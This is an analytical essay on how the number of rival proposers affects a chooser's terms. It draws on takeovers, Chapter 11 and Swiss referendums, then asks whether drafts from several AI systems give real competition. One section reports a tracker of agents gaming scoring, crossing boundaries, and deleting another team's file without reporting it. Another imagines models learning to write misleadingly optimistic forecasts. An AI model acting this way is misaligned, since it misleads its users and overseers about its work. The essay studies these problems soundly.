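In a laboratory, the experimenter decides how many proposers each chooser faces. Elsewhere, that number usually depends on somebody's decision, and the reasons for the decision may also affect the terms the chooser gets. For example, a company that approaches ten possible buyers may differ in other ways from one that talks to a single buyer. In takeovers, US bankruptcies and Swiss referendums, a chooser with a veto faces one proposer in some cases and several in others.

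### Company takeovers

When one company wants to buy another, its bid is a proposal to the target company's shareholders. If they refuse it, the status quo holds and the target stays independent. The target's board usually negotiates first and decides which other buyers to approach.

Target shareholders tend to do well. *Synergistic gains from corporate acquisitions* (Bradley, Desai and Kim, 1988) estimated that acquisitions raised the two companies' combined value by 7.4% and the target's value by about 32%, according to EventStudyTools' *Event Studies in M&A Research*. A note in *Takeovers, Freezeouts, and Risk Arbitrage* puts the bidders' share of the total gain in that study at only about 10%.

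This split looks like the result of strong competition, since a lone proposer should keep nearly everything, but most targets receive only one public bid. *Negotiation under the threat of an auction* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2008) cites one study with an average of 1.1 bidders per deal and another in which rivals contested fewer than 3% of 11,393 deals.

*Corporate Takeovers* (1988) compared takeover targets that attracted one bidder with targets that attracted several. Just after the first bid, the two groups had gained about the same amount. After the second bid, the contested targets had gained significantly more. The timing suggests that the rival's arrival caused the extra gain. But a second bid may also lead investors to conclude that the company is worth more than they thought. Rivals are also most likely to come forward when the first bid leaves a lot of value unclaimed.

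Much of the competition to buy a company happens before any bid is public. In *How Are Firms Sold?*, Boone and Mulherin (2007) studied the period before the public announcement and found that about half of their targets in the 1990s had held a private auction among several bidders, while the other half had negotiated with just one. In the auctions, sellers contacted between nine and ten potential bidders on average, but only about one bid publicly.

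Boone and Mulherin found that target shareholders gained about as much from negotiated sales as from auctions, although they should gain more from auctions if competition moves the surplus to them. Aktas and colleagues found much the same in 591 deals from 1994 to 2006. The average premium, measured against the target's share price four weeks before the announcement, was 45.9% in auctions and 42.8% in negotiations, a difference that chance could easily explain.

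One explanation is that a lone bidder still has to worry about rivals that have not appeared. Suppose a takeover by the first bidder would create 100 units of surplus. An auction would bring the shareholders 70 on average and cost them 5 to run, so they will refuse any offer below 65. The bidder therefore offers 65, and nobody holds an auction. A researcher who compared this deal with an auction at 70 might conclude that competition is worth 5 units to the shareholders, even though they already received 65 because an auction was possible.

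Aktas and colleagues model this situation, except that their bidder doesn't know exactly what an auction would cost the seller. It therefore sometimes offers too little and ends up in an auction, where its rejected offer is the minimum price. The bidder's first offer is higher when it expects more rivals in the auction.

They could not observe those expected rivals, so they tested the idea with signs of a busy takeover market. In the 286 deals with only one bidder, premiums were higher when there had been many recent deals in the target's industry and when buyout funds were more active. Merger waves and recessions had no clear effect. In a larger sample of about 2,400 deals, which did not separate auctions from negotiations, none of the signs had a clear effect. The published version, *Negotiations under the threat of an auction* (Aktas, de Bodt and Roll, 2010), concludes that the threat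 of rivals raises premiums in negotiated deals and that auction costs lower them. However, takeover markets are often busy when credit is cheap and buyers are optimistic, and either could raise premiums without a threat from rivals.

The threat also depends on what the bidder believes. *Auctions or Negotiations?* quotes a senior investment banker who had run many "auctions" with only one bidder. The bank kept that bidder out of the central room to make it think it had competition.

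Another explanation is that each seller picks the method that works better for it, which can make average prices equal even when the choice matters a lot. Gentry and Stroup (2019), in *Entry Competition in Takeover Auctions*, also found similar average prices, but estimated that some companies do better with an auction and others with a negotiation. Auctions work better when buyers are unsure what the target is worth, as in consumer products and finance. An unsure buyer has more reason to enter, because a closer look might show that the target is worth a lot to it. Negotiation works better when the value is clearer, as in oil and chemicals, because the first bidder then has to offer more to keep rivals away.

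Inviting more bidders does not guarantee better terms. Carlin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bidder Pools in Mergers and Acquisitions*, studied 604 completed US deals from 2005 to 2019, each with at least two bidders. Targets that contacted seven bidders or fewer earned about 7 percentage points more than those that contacted more. The total gain from the merger was about the same in both groups, so targets that contacted fewer bidders got a larger share.

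Carlin and colleagues suggest that these targets needed fewer bidders because their bidders were more alike. In their model, part of a target's value is common to all bidders and the rest is specific to each one. In the earlier auction with two bidders, whose values ranged from 0 to 1, the winner kept 1/3 on average under the second-best rule. If half of each bidder's value were common to both, the winner would keep only 1/6, the same as with five independent bidders. *Bidder-Specific Synergies and the Evolution of Acquirer Returns* supports the same rule with evidence on acquirers, who earned more when a merger's gains were more specific to them.

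Carlin and colleagues measured the similarity between bidders by how closely share prices in the target's industry moved together. But the advantage of contacting fewer bidders remained after they controlled for this, so either the measure misses much of the similarity or something else also matters. They do not claim that contacting fewer bidders causes higher returns.

The number of bidders contacted is also a poor measure of competition. More than half of potential bidders decline an invitation to an auction, according to Gentry and Stroup. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Pre-Public M&A Negotiations* (2020) instead measured the share of bidders who made proposals after signing confidentiality agreements. In 780 US deals from 2004 to 2017, a higher share was associated with higher premiums and lower returns for the winning bidder. A few serious rivals may therefore help the target's shareholders more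 than many invitations.

Each invitation can also be costly for the seller, because bidders usually want to see confidential information. Kim and Zheng (2025), in *How Costly to Sell a Company?*, used data from 287 US deals to estimate a model in which bidders value a target less once others in its industry have seen its secrets. They found that the cost of running an auction is considerable. An extra proposer can thus shrink the surplus it competes for, which does not happen in the 100-unit game.

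### Chapter 11 bankruptcy

Chapter 11 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a company that can't pay its debts keep operating while it reorganises. A plan sets out what each group of creditors will receive. Creditors vote on the plan and a court must confirm it, but at first only the company (the debtor) may propose one.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Code's *Section 1121* gives most debtors 120 days to file a plan without competition. A debtor that files in time has until day 180 to win acceptance. A judge may shorten or lengthen these periods for good reason, but since 2005 cannot extend the first beyond 18 months or the second beyond 20. Justia's *Who Can File a Chapter 11 Plan* explains that a creditor or the trustee may file a rival plan after the exclusive period.

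Exclusivity is meant to let the debtor negotiate a settlement without interference. Before 2005, judges commonly extended it indefinitely, and rival plans were rare, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Many people thought the debtor's control helped resolve cases. Others blamed it for delay and expense, and the 18-month limit was apparently Congress's response.

Exclusivity also restricts what creditors can say to one another. National Law Review's *In re PWM Property Management* describes a case in which creditors tried to file their own plan and seek support for it during the exclusive period. The court ruled that this went beyond discussing acceptable terms with other creditors, and that the creditors needed its approval before asking for support.

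In theory, a deadline can help creditors even if nobody files a rival plan. Suppose they would get 80 units from their own plan and 40 if the company closed and sold its assets. Each month of delay costs them 1 unit, and they could adopt their plan as soon as exclusivity ended.

| Exclusivity remaining | Lowest offer creditors should accept now |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 76 |
| 18 months | 62 |
| No end in sight | 40 |

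With an 18-month limit, the debtor has to offer at least 62 from the first day. If drafting a rival plan would cost the creditors 5 units, that minimum falls to 57. In this example, the debtor has a strong incentive to make an acceptable offer before the deadline, so rival plans could remain rare even if the limit worked well.

Delay hurts the debtor too, and its managers may lose their jobs if the company closes. The limit may therefore have less effect than the example suggests.

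Before 2005, courts often used their discretion to keep a single proposer in place through indefinite extensions, but this doesn't show how much creditors lost as a result. Comparing creditors' recoveries before and after 2005 wouldn't isolate the effect of the limit on extensions either, because the limit directly affects only long cases and a financial crisis began within a few years.

Comparing cases with and without rival plans can also mislead because creditors are more likely to write their own plan when talks with the debtor have failed. Those cases may be slow even if the rival plans speed them up. In one small-business case, on which Judge Nugent wrote an appeal opinion, a creditor filed a plan to liquidate the company more than 300 days after the case began. The court confirmed the plan 34 months into the case, but much of that time had passed before the creditor filed it.

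### Swiss initiatives and counter-proposals

In Switzerland, a group that collects 100,000 signatures within 18 months can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment. Parliament can't stop a valid initiative from reaching the ballot, but it can put a counter-proposal beside it. The voters are the chooser, and existing law is the status quo.

The *Federal Act of 17 December 1976 on Political Rights* requires three questions on the ballot paper:

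1. Do you prefer the initiative to the existing law?
2. Do you prefer the counter-proposal to the existing law?
3. If both are preferred to the existing law, which of them should take effect?

Voters may say yes to both proposals. An amendment passes only with a majority of the votes cast and a majority of the cantons, Switzerland's states. If both proposals pass, the third question decides between them.

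If the people and the cantons answer the third question differently, the proposal with the higher combined score takes effect. Under the constitutional rule, reproduced in International IDEA's *What happens when there is a valid alternative proposal?*, that score is the proposal's percentage of the popular vote plus its percentage of the cantonal vote. Suppose the initiative wins 52% of the people and 10.5 of the 23 cantonal votes, or about 46%, for a total of 98. The counter-proposal then has 48% of the people and 54% of the cantons, for a total of 102, so it takes effect.

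Competition between proposals helps voters only if they can support one improvement without giving up another. Otherwise, a second proposal can protect the status quo by splitting the yes vote. Suppose 60% of voters want change and are evenly divided over which of two proposals they prefer. If they may support only one, each proposal gets 30% and both fail. If they may support both, each can get 60%, and the third question, which asks which proposal voters prefer, settles the winner. Liechtenstein National Administration's *The "double yes"* explains that parliament in neighbouring Liechtenstein used to benefit from such splits, because voters regularly divided their yes votes between an initiative and a counter-proposal and neither reached a majority.

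Swiss authorities usually write a counter-proposal when they think an initiative is too radical but raises an important issue, according to International IDEA's *Which institutions can propose an alternative to proposals*. The counter-proposal tends to fall between the initiative and the status quo, which does not necessarily make it better for voters.

Suppose the status quo is 0, which parliament likes best. The deciding voter wants 5 and the initiative's backers want 8. (This leaves out the requirement for a majority of cantons.) An initiative for 8 would pass on its own, because 8 is closer to 5 than 0 is. Parliament can beat it with a counter-proposal just above 2, which is slightly closer to 5 than 8 is. The outcome moves from 8 to about 2, but the deciding voter is hardly any better off.

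Parliament has this advantage because it sees the initiative before it writes its own draft. The backers can protect themselves by proposing 5, which no counter-proposal can beat with the deciding voter. They prefer 5 to 2, so competition produces that voter's preferred outcome if the backers know what it is and expect parliament to respond. If they misjudge the voter, parliament can exploit the mistake.

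Actual votes don't always follow this pattern. In November 2010, Swiss voters accepted an initiative to deport foreigners who had committed certain crimes and rejected parliament's milder counter-proposal. Voters who want a strict law and voters who want no change can both reject a compromise.

Comparing initiatives with and without counter-proposals gives a biased estimate of the counter-proposals' effect, because parliament is more likely to write one when it fears that an initiative will pass. Initiatives that faced a counter-proposal might therefore pass more often than the rest, even if counter-proposals took votes away from them.

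An initiative can also change the law without winning a vote. Parliament may respond with an *indirect counter-proposal*, an ordinary law that does not appear beside the initiative on the ballot. If the backers like the law enough, they can withdraw their initiative. Counting only the initiatives that voters approve would miss this effect.

To measure the effect of the threat of an initiative, researchers have to establish what parliament would have done without it. They can compare places that allow initiatives with places that don't, but the places that introduced initiatives may already have had more responsive legislatures. A stronger test would compare the same legislature before and after a change in the number of signatures required, provided little else changed at the same time.

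### Who could propose and who paid

The three institutions differ in who may become a rival proposer and who pays for its draft.

| Setting | Who may propose | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Takeovers | Any bidder can make an offer, but the board decides whom to invite and who sees confidential information | Bidders pay for their own research, and the target pays to run the sale |
| Chapter 11 | The debtor alone at first, then creditors or a trustee | The debtor's assets pay for its plan, while a creditor usually pays for its own |
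| Swiss initiatives | Any group with enough signatures, and parliament in response | The group pays for its draft and campaign, and taxpayers pay for parliament's draft |

A bidder that wins a takeover keeps its share of the gain, which can cover the cost of its research. A creditor has less reason to pay for a rival plan, because other creditors share the benefit. Suppose a plan costs 3 units to prepare and would raise the creditors' total recovery by 10. A creditor with a fifth of the claims would gain only 2, so it would not pay for the plan alone, even though the creditors as a group would gain 7 after the cost. Money spent on the debtor's plan also reduces what is left for creditors, so they help pay for the proposal they may want to replace.

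The backers of a Swiss initiative face a similar problem, since everybody lives under the new law whether or not they helped pay for the campaign. Any group of citizens can propose an initiative, but the group needs members who care enough about the policy to pay for the campaign themselves.

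## Are AI systems from different developers independent proposers?

Rival bidders for a company have different owners, and each wants the deal for itself. AI systems from different developers also have different owners, but they may write very similar drafts. They may make the same mistakes, use the same words and ideas, or prefer the same outcomes.

If every system overlooks the same flaw in a contract, the flaw will be in every draft. If the systems have the same ideas, the chooser has less to pick from. But outcome-motivated proposers stop competing only when they share preferences, as with the proposers at 5 and 4 on the policy line. Two systems with opposite aims would each still have a reason to make the chooser a better offer than the other, even if their drafts read alike.

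### The same mistakes

Researchers often look for shared mistakes by checking how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, did this for every pair of models on two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If wrong answers were random |
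|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

More accurate models more often gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies. On Helm, agreement rose by about 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of accuracy, and a shared company added 2 points. On HuggingFace, a shared company mattered more, adding about 7 points. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection.

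These models are now old, but newer ones also share mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models as judges that pick the better of two answers. On one test, frontier judges (the most capable models available) from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones. Gemini models had a correlation of 0.40 with one another, so judges from different developers were no more independent than the Gemini models were. The correlation between a frontier judge and an open-weight one, which anybody can download, was only 0.07.

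The correlation was higher still in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. Earlier research on human forecasters typically found correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. Some correlation is unavoidable, because everyone who gives a 70% chance to an event that doesn't happen is wrong in the same direction. The comparison with humans is rough because the human figures come from separate research.

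Asking more systems adds little when their errors are highly correlated. If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, averaging their forecasts multiplies that error by √(r + (1 − r)/n), where r is the correlation between their errors. Averaging three forecasts reduces the error by 32% if the correlation is 0.2, but by only 8% if it is 0.77. With a correlation of 0.77, even an unlimited number of forecasters could not reduce the error by more than about 12%.

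The leaderboard comparisons probably exaggerate how similar the models are, because they assume that every wrong answer is equally likely. Suppose a question has three wrong answers, and of the models that get it wrong, 70% choose one of them and 15% choose each of the others. Two unrelated models that both get it wrong would then choose the same answer 0.7² + 0.15² + 0.15² = 54% of the time, not the 33% expected if all three were equally likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by checking how often other models' wrong answers to the same question match.

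Models may also favor certain answer positions, whatever the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) allowed for such biases and still found confident mistakes that GPT-4.1 and Claude models shared, although one comparison used only 12 questions and was not statistically significant. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (Ali, 2026) looked for questions that 24 models tended to get right or wrong together. Apart from overall skill, the strongest pattern was a preference for certain answer letters, and it depended on one small model.

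These corrections help explain why models agree, but they matter less to a chooser. If every system makes the same tempting mistake, every draft will contain it, whatever the reason.

### The same words and ideas

Many choices in a draft have no right answer. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) asked 105 models to name one example from each of 95 categories, such as a tree or a tool, and also to "pick a word". Each model answered each prompt eight times. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. When the models could pick any word, they chose "serendipity" 46% of the time.

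Models from the major developers were at least as uniform as the whole group, so small or obscure models did not cause this uniformity. The models' answers were also more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories that Parikh could compare. When models did not give the most common answer, they tended to agree on the next one. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than "ketchup" were "mustard".

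*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) studied longer answers to 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. The researchers used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

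Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that unrelated requests are a poor comparison because two answers to the same request share a topic, vocabulary and format even if their ideas differ. They found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers to the same request with different ideas scored above 0.8, one of the original study's thresholds for similarity. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

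Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the study's best-known example, in which models asked for a metaphor about time seemed to give only two groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5% of the answers compared time to a river. The answers also included 36 other comparisons, although many appeared only when a model gave a list. Neither study compared the models' answers with people's answers to the same requests.

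### When similar drafts sharpen competition

Suppose n systems each write a draft, and the surplus from each draft follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 70 units and a standard deviation of 10. Any two drafts have correlation r. The surplus from draft i is then

70 + 10 × (√r × Z + √(1 − r) × E_i)

Here Z is luck that all the drafts share, such as the difficulty of the problem, and E_i is luck that affects only draft i. Z and the E_i are independent, and each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

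Z raises or lowers every draft equally, so it does not affect which draft is best or how far it leads. Both depend only on individual luck, which correlation scales down by a factor of √(1 − r). The average gain from taking the best of n drafts over a random one therefore shrinks by the same factor, as does the average gap between the best two. If the systems are selection-motivated, the winner keeps that gap under the second-best rule.

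| Drafts | Correlation | Surplus from the best draft | Chooser gets | Winner keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 75.6 | 64.4 | 11.3 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 74.4 | 65.6 | 8.7 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 72.5 | 67.5 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 0 | 81.6 | 75.0 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 79.0 | 73.8 | 5.2 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 75.2 | 72.2 | 3.0 |

The winner always keeps less when the drafts are more alike. With two drafts, the chooser also gets more when they are more alike, because the closer competition outweighs the loss of quality. With three, the chooser gets 70 on average, however alike the drafts are. With five, the chooser would do better with more varied drafts, since even the second-best is then usually good.

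Competition can't remove a mistake that appears in every draft. If all the systems overlook a drawback worth 15 units, the best and second-best drafts are both worth 15 less, and the chooser loses 15. Adding another system that makes the same mistake would not recover any of that loss.

The example probably also understates how often all the drafts are poor. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 15 leading models on 480 questions, and all 15 failed the same 3.3% of them. A normal-distribution model based on the average correlation predicted a far lower figure. The gap remained when the pool included only one model from each developer.

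### The same preferences

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a coffee mug or physicists discovering a new particle. From these choices they estimated how much each model valued each outcome. More capable models had more similar values, even across developers. Many of the models also had similar, left-leaning preferences among 150 US policy proposals.

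Later tests suggest that newer models are still alike. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Values Dashboard* tests models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 by having them choose between pairs of people, companies or countries, for example by picking the one whose growing influence they would welcome more. Parikh describes the resulting rankings as nearly identical. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a political test that researchers repeated dozens of times on 16 leading models. Fifteen consistently landed on the libertarian left.

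In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) studied nine models and 100 pairs of opposing positions, such as renewable energy and fossil fuels. They told a model which position other AI agents supported and asked it to choose. They varied the size of the majority to separate the model's own leaning from its tendency to follow the group. Most pairs of models had positively correlated leanings. The correlation was stronger within a family of models than between developers, so models from different developers were somewhat more independent of each other but showed little opposition.

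Similarity between models is a problem for a chooser mainly when the chooser wants something the models don't offer. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 models with 15,000 people in five countries. The people chose among replies to everyday requests, and the models wrote their own replies. The researchers scored the people and the models on two scales, one from traditional to secular values and the other from an emphasis on security to one on self-expression.

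People's scores spread widely around the middle, but all 21 models leaned toward secular values and self-expression when they wrote in English. Only 41% of people scored within the models' range. The other 59% were more traditional than every model or put more weight on security than every model did. On that scale, they are like a chooser at 0 with all the proposers on one side, so market alignment fails for them.

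However, a model's usual reply may not show what it would try to achieve as a proposer. Zhang and colleagues found that models could express other values when asked, so the lean is partly a default. Mazeika and colleagues did find that the largest models picked the outcome they valued most in over 60% of open-ended questions, so the estimated values predict some behaviour. But none of these experiments tests whether a model would withhold terms that a chooser wants to get an outcome the model prefers.

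A model's preferences also change with the task. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and again with no task. The models' rankings of 50 outcomes hardly changed, with an average correlation of 0.96 between settings, but on average 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the typical pair of outcomes, the rate at which a model would trade one for the other was 2.47 times as high in one setting as in another.

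This instability doesn't necessarily make the systems more independent. When Trhlik and colleagues asked about countries instead, all five models shifted toward poorer countries, relative to their own averages, when the task was a video script, and toward richer ones when the prompt gave no task. If a chooser sends every system the same request, its wording may push all the drafts in the same direction.

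### When similar aims defeat competition

The effect of correlation reverses if the systems are outcome-motivated. Suppose each system's ideal on the policy line follows a normal distribution centred on the chooser's ideal of 0, and any two systems' ideals have correlation r. Competition brings policy to 0 if at least one system's ideal is on each side of 0. The chance that all the ideals are on the same side is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π with two systems and 1/4 + 3 × arcsin(r)/(2π) with three, with arcsin(r) in radians.

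| Correlation between ideals | Two systems on the same side | Three systems on the same side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0.4 | 63% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 80% | 69% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

When the quality of the drafts had a correlation of 0.8, a selection-motivated winner kept less than half of what it would otherwise have kept. If the ideals of three outcome-motivated systems have the same correlation, all three fall on the same side of the chooser's ideal about 69% of the time, so no system opposes the others. The chooser can then get its ideal policy only if one of the systems also wants it.

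A bias that all the systems share makes this worse. Suppose the systems' ideals are centred on 5 instead of 0 and vary independently with a standard deviation of 2. Each system then has a 0.6% chance of being on the other side of the chooser, and a group of five has a 3% chance of including one that is.

Drafts that cover several issues give the systems more ways to disagree, which can restore competition, as in the earlier two-issue example.

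### Large differences in cheating

Models with similar opinions can behave very differently. In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) writes in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary to finish the job. In one case, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using, then finished without reporting it.

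The table combines figures from Gray Swan and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the tracker.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
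| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The three Google models range from 8.0% to 62.8%, so knowing a model's developer doesn't help much in predicting how it will behave. A chooser that wants proposers that differ from one another would have to compare the models themselves.

These differences don't provide the opposition that outcome-motivated competition needs. If 0 on a line represents honest work, some models are much further from 0 than others, but no two are on opposite sides. A system that rarely cheats can still help a chooser, as the moderate proposer at 2 did, provided the chooser can identify it. The overall cheating rates also don't show whether the models cheat in the same scenarios.

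### Judges with the drafters' blind spots

A chooser may use another AI system to compare long drafts, but that judge may share the drafters' mistakes. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers to mark those of the others. Judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from their own company, because they marked a wrong answer as correct when they had made the same mistake. They also underrated more accurate models, because they marked right answers as wrong on questions they had got wrong themselves. An AI judge might therefore overlook a flaw in most of the drafts and reject the one draft that avoids it.

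When judges make correlated errors, a panel of them provides less evidence than the same number of independent judges would. The six frontier models used as judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* had an average error correlation of 0.44. By the usual formula, they were equivalent to only 6/(1 + 5 × 0.44), or about 1.9, independent judges.

A less accurate judge can still be useful if it makes different mistakes. Suppose two frontier judges each pick the worse of two drafts 10% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong 1% of the time, but with a correlation of 0.42, both are wrong about 5% of the time. If one is replaced with an open-weight judge that is wrong 25% of the time but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.07 with the other's, both are wrong only about 3% of the time. However, the chooser then has more disagreements to look into, about 28% of cases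 instead of 10%.

### Why the systems are alike

The most common explanation for shared preferences is that developers train their models on much of the same text. Mazeika and colleagues and De Marzo and colleagues both suggest this, although neither study tests it directly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may also share data pipelines or train on text that other models generated. A system trained on a rival's output could pick up the rival's mistakes and preferences as well as its skills.

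The data can't be the whole explanation, because tuning makes a large difference. Parikh examined three openly available training pipelines that had saved the model at each stage. The models moved most toward the common answers during supervised fine-tuning, when developers train a model to imitate example replies. Later stages changed little. Models with light tuning or a distinctive persona gave the most unusual answers. The models were also not simply repeating common words, since only 14 of the 96 categories had a favourite answer that was also the most common in general use among the words the models gave.

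Some of the growing agreement may come from models becoming more like people. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) found that agreement above a baseline rose from 0.056 for pairs of 2024 models to 0.178 for pairs of 2026 models. Despite the title, the models' agreement with human readers rose by a similar factor. A larger share of the 2026 models were closed models from the leading developers, so the comparison can't separate the effect of time from those of size and developer. Parikh found no general trend over time after allowing for the type of model. GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen models became more uniform across releases, but Claude became less uniform in its fifth generation.

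Developers could make their systems differ more. Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences to match those of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. But if every developer adopted the same assembly's views, their systems would again share whatever biases the assembly had.

Choosers can also ask for variety. Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the instructions reliably made a model's answers more varied. When Zhang and colleagues asked single models for sets of four replies that represented diverse values, the share of sets with at least one traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one that emphasised security rose from 30% to 53%. In their training experiments, other models learned a wider range of preferences from replies that one model wrote this way than from ordinary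 replies by 21 models.

But four drafts from one system still come from a single proposer, which has no rival to outbid.

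## Would drafts from several AI systems restore human bargaining power?

Suppose an AI system drafts a city's annual budget, and the city council can only approve or reject it. If the council rejects the draft, the city's own staff write a simpler budget, which serves as the status quo. The best possible budget creates 100 units of value to divide between the council's goals and the drafter's. The drafter gets nothing from the staff's budget.

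While the city still has experienced staff, the budget they could write is worth 80 units to the council. The city then stops replacing staff who retire, and its value falls to 50 and later to 20. The council still has its veto, but a lone drafter can now keep 80 units instead of 20.

If three equally good systems submit drafts and each wants its own chosen, competition makes them give up all 100 units, however weak the staff have become. But the council relied on the people who could write a budget to evaluate one too, so as their skills decline, it also gets worse at comparing drafts. The last column below assumes that the council identifies the best draft 90%, then 70%, then 50% of the time, and otherwise picks at random, but can still tell when a draft is worse than the staff's budget.

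| Value of the staff's budget | Council gets from a lone drafter | From three drafters, if it always finds the best draft | From three drafters, if it often can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 100 | 98 |
| 50 | 50 | 100 | 85 |
| 20 | 20 | 100 | 60 |

In the last column, competition adds 18 units at first and 40 by the end, so the council needs rival drafts most when its staff are weakest. Its total still falls from 98 to 60, because rival drafts can't make up for the lost ability to compare them.

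### Who is the proposer, and what does it want?

A developer is selection-motivated if it earns more when the council adopts its model's draft. But developers often charge for use, whether or not the customer adopts the result. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, costs $8 per million tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and $40 per million it writes (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*). On one coding test, its tasks cost an average of $6.72 each. A council that asks three systems for a budget would pay for all three drafts.

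This removes one obstacle to competition, since a rival no longer risks losing its drafting costs. The payments are also small. If a budget took a thousand times as much work as one of those coding tasks, a draft would cost less than $7,000.

But if the developer gets paid either way, its reward for being chosen is future business, such as next year's budget or orders from other cities. A long contract weakens that reward. Collina and colleagues suggest that the game in which a user relies on one model could describe a customer who tries several providers and then signs with one. Their guarantee assumes that each provider commits to a model beforehand. If the provider can change the model during the contract, the council is back to dealing with a single drafter until the contract ends.

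Developers may care about outcomes too. Collina and colleagues mention a concern that some developers train their models to pull users toward the developers' own politics. They also note that the strategic party could be an AI system, because AI systems already help train other models in limited ways. A model with aims of its own would also care about outcomes. Its developer would receive the revenue, so the prospect of a sale would not by itself give the model a reason to improve its offer. Three such models would help the council only if their preferences differed, and tests suggest that they often don't.

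Training can make a model act as if it wanted to be chosen. Developers have people or other models compare pairs of answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Users choose among the finished products, and developers build on the versions that sell. A model shaped this way may write whichever draft is most likely to be chosen, whether or not it has any aims.

But both kinds of selection reward the draft that looks best at the time. Suppose one draft closes a budget gap by cutting services and is worth 90 units to the council. Another closes it with an optimistic forecast of tax revenue, and the council thinks it is worth 95 when it is really worth 70. The optimistic draft wins, the other systems learn to write optimistic forecasts, and the council ends up with 70. It would have done better if the first draft had had no rivals. The council could ask each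 system to check the others' forecasts, or pay a bonus only if the year's accounts confirm the forecast.

### Many proposals and a human choice

Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes how to organise AI systems so that people keep making the decisions. Some systems write plans, others criticise them, people choose one, and further systems carry it out within a fixed schedule and budget. Drexler compares this to travel planning, where a system can suggest several trips but books only the one a person picks. He intends the model for long projects such as building a factory or developing a drug, and accepts that a single agent may be better for fast tasks like driving.

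Competition is only part of how this would protect people. Drexler thinks of the planning systems as text generators that respond to a goal in their instructions and have no goal of their own. Such a system has no reason to slant a budget, so even a single one would leave the council with the full 100 units. Competition matters if that assumption is wrong and the planner, or the company behind it, has a stake in the result.

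One reader replied that choosing among plans gives people very little control. Picking one plan out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits about what a person wants. Even someone who read four billion plans would convey only 32 bits, or four bytes, while a serious plan runs to thousands of bytes. The same reader suggested having the system write two versions at a time and revise after each comparison. Four billion versions would then yield two billion bits.

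By this measure, a council choosing among three drafts conveys less than two bits. But in the game with 100 units, the chooser conveys only one bit by picking between two offers, and still gets nearly all the units. The proposers already know what the chooser wants, and they improve their offers because they expect it to pick the better one. The objection is stronger when the drafters don't know what the council wants, but the council could then comment on the first drafts and let all three systems revise.

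Collina and colleagues point out that many chatbots remember earlier conversations and can build a profile of each user, so drafters may come to know the council well. A lone drafter could use that profile to find the worst budget the council would still accept, while rivals competing to have their drafts selected would use it to write a budget the council likes more.

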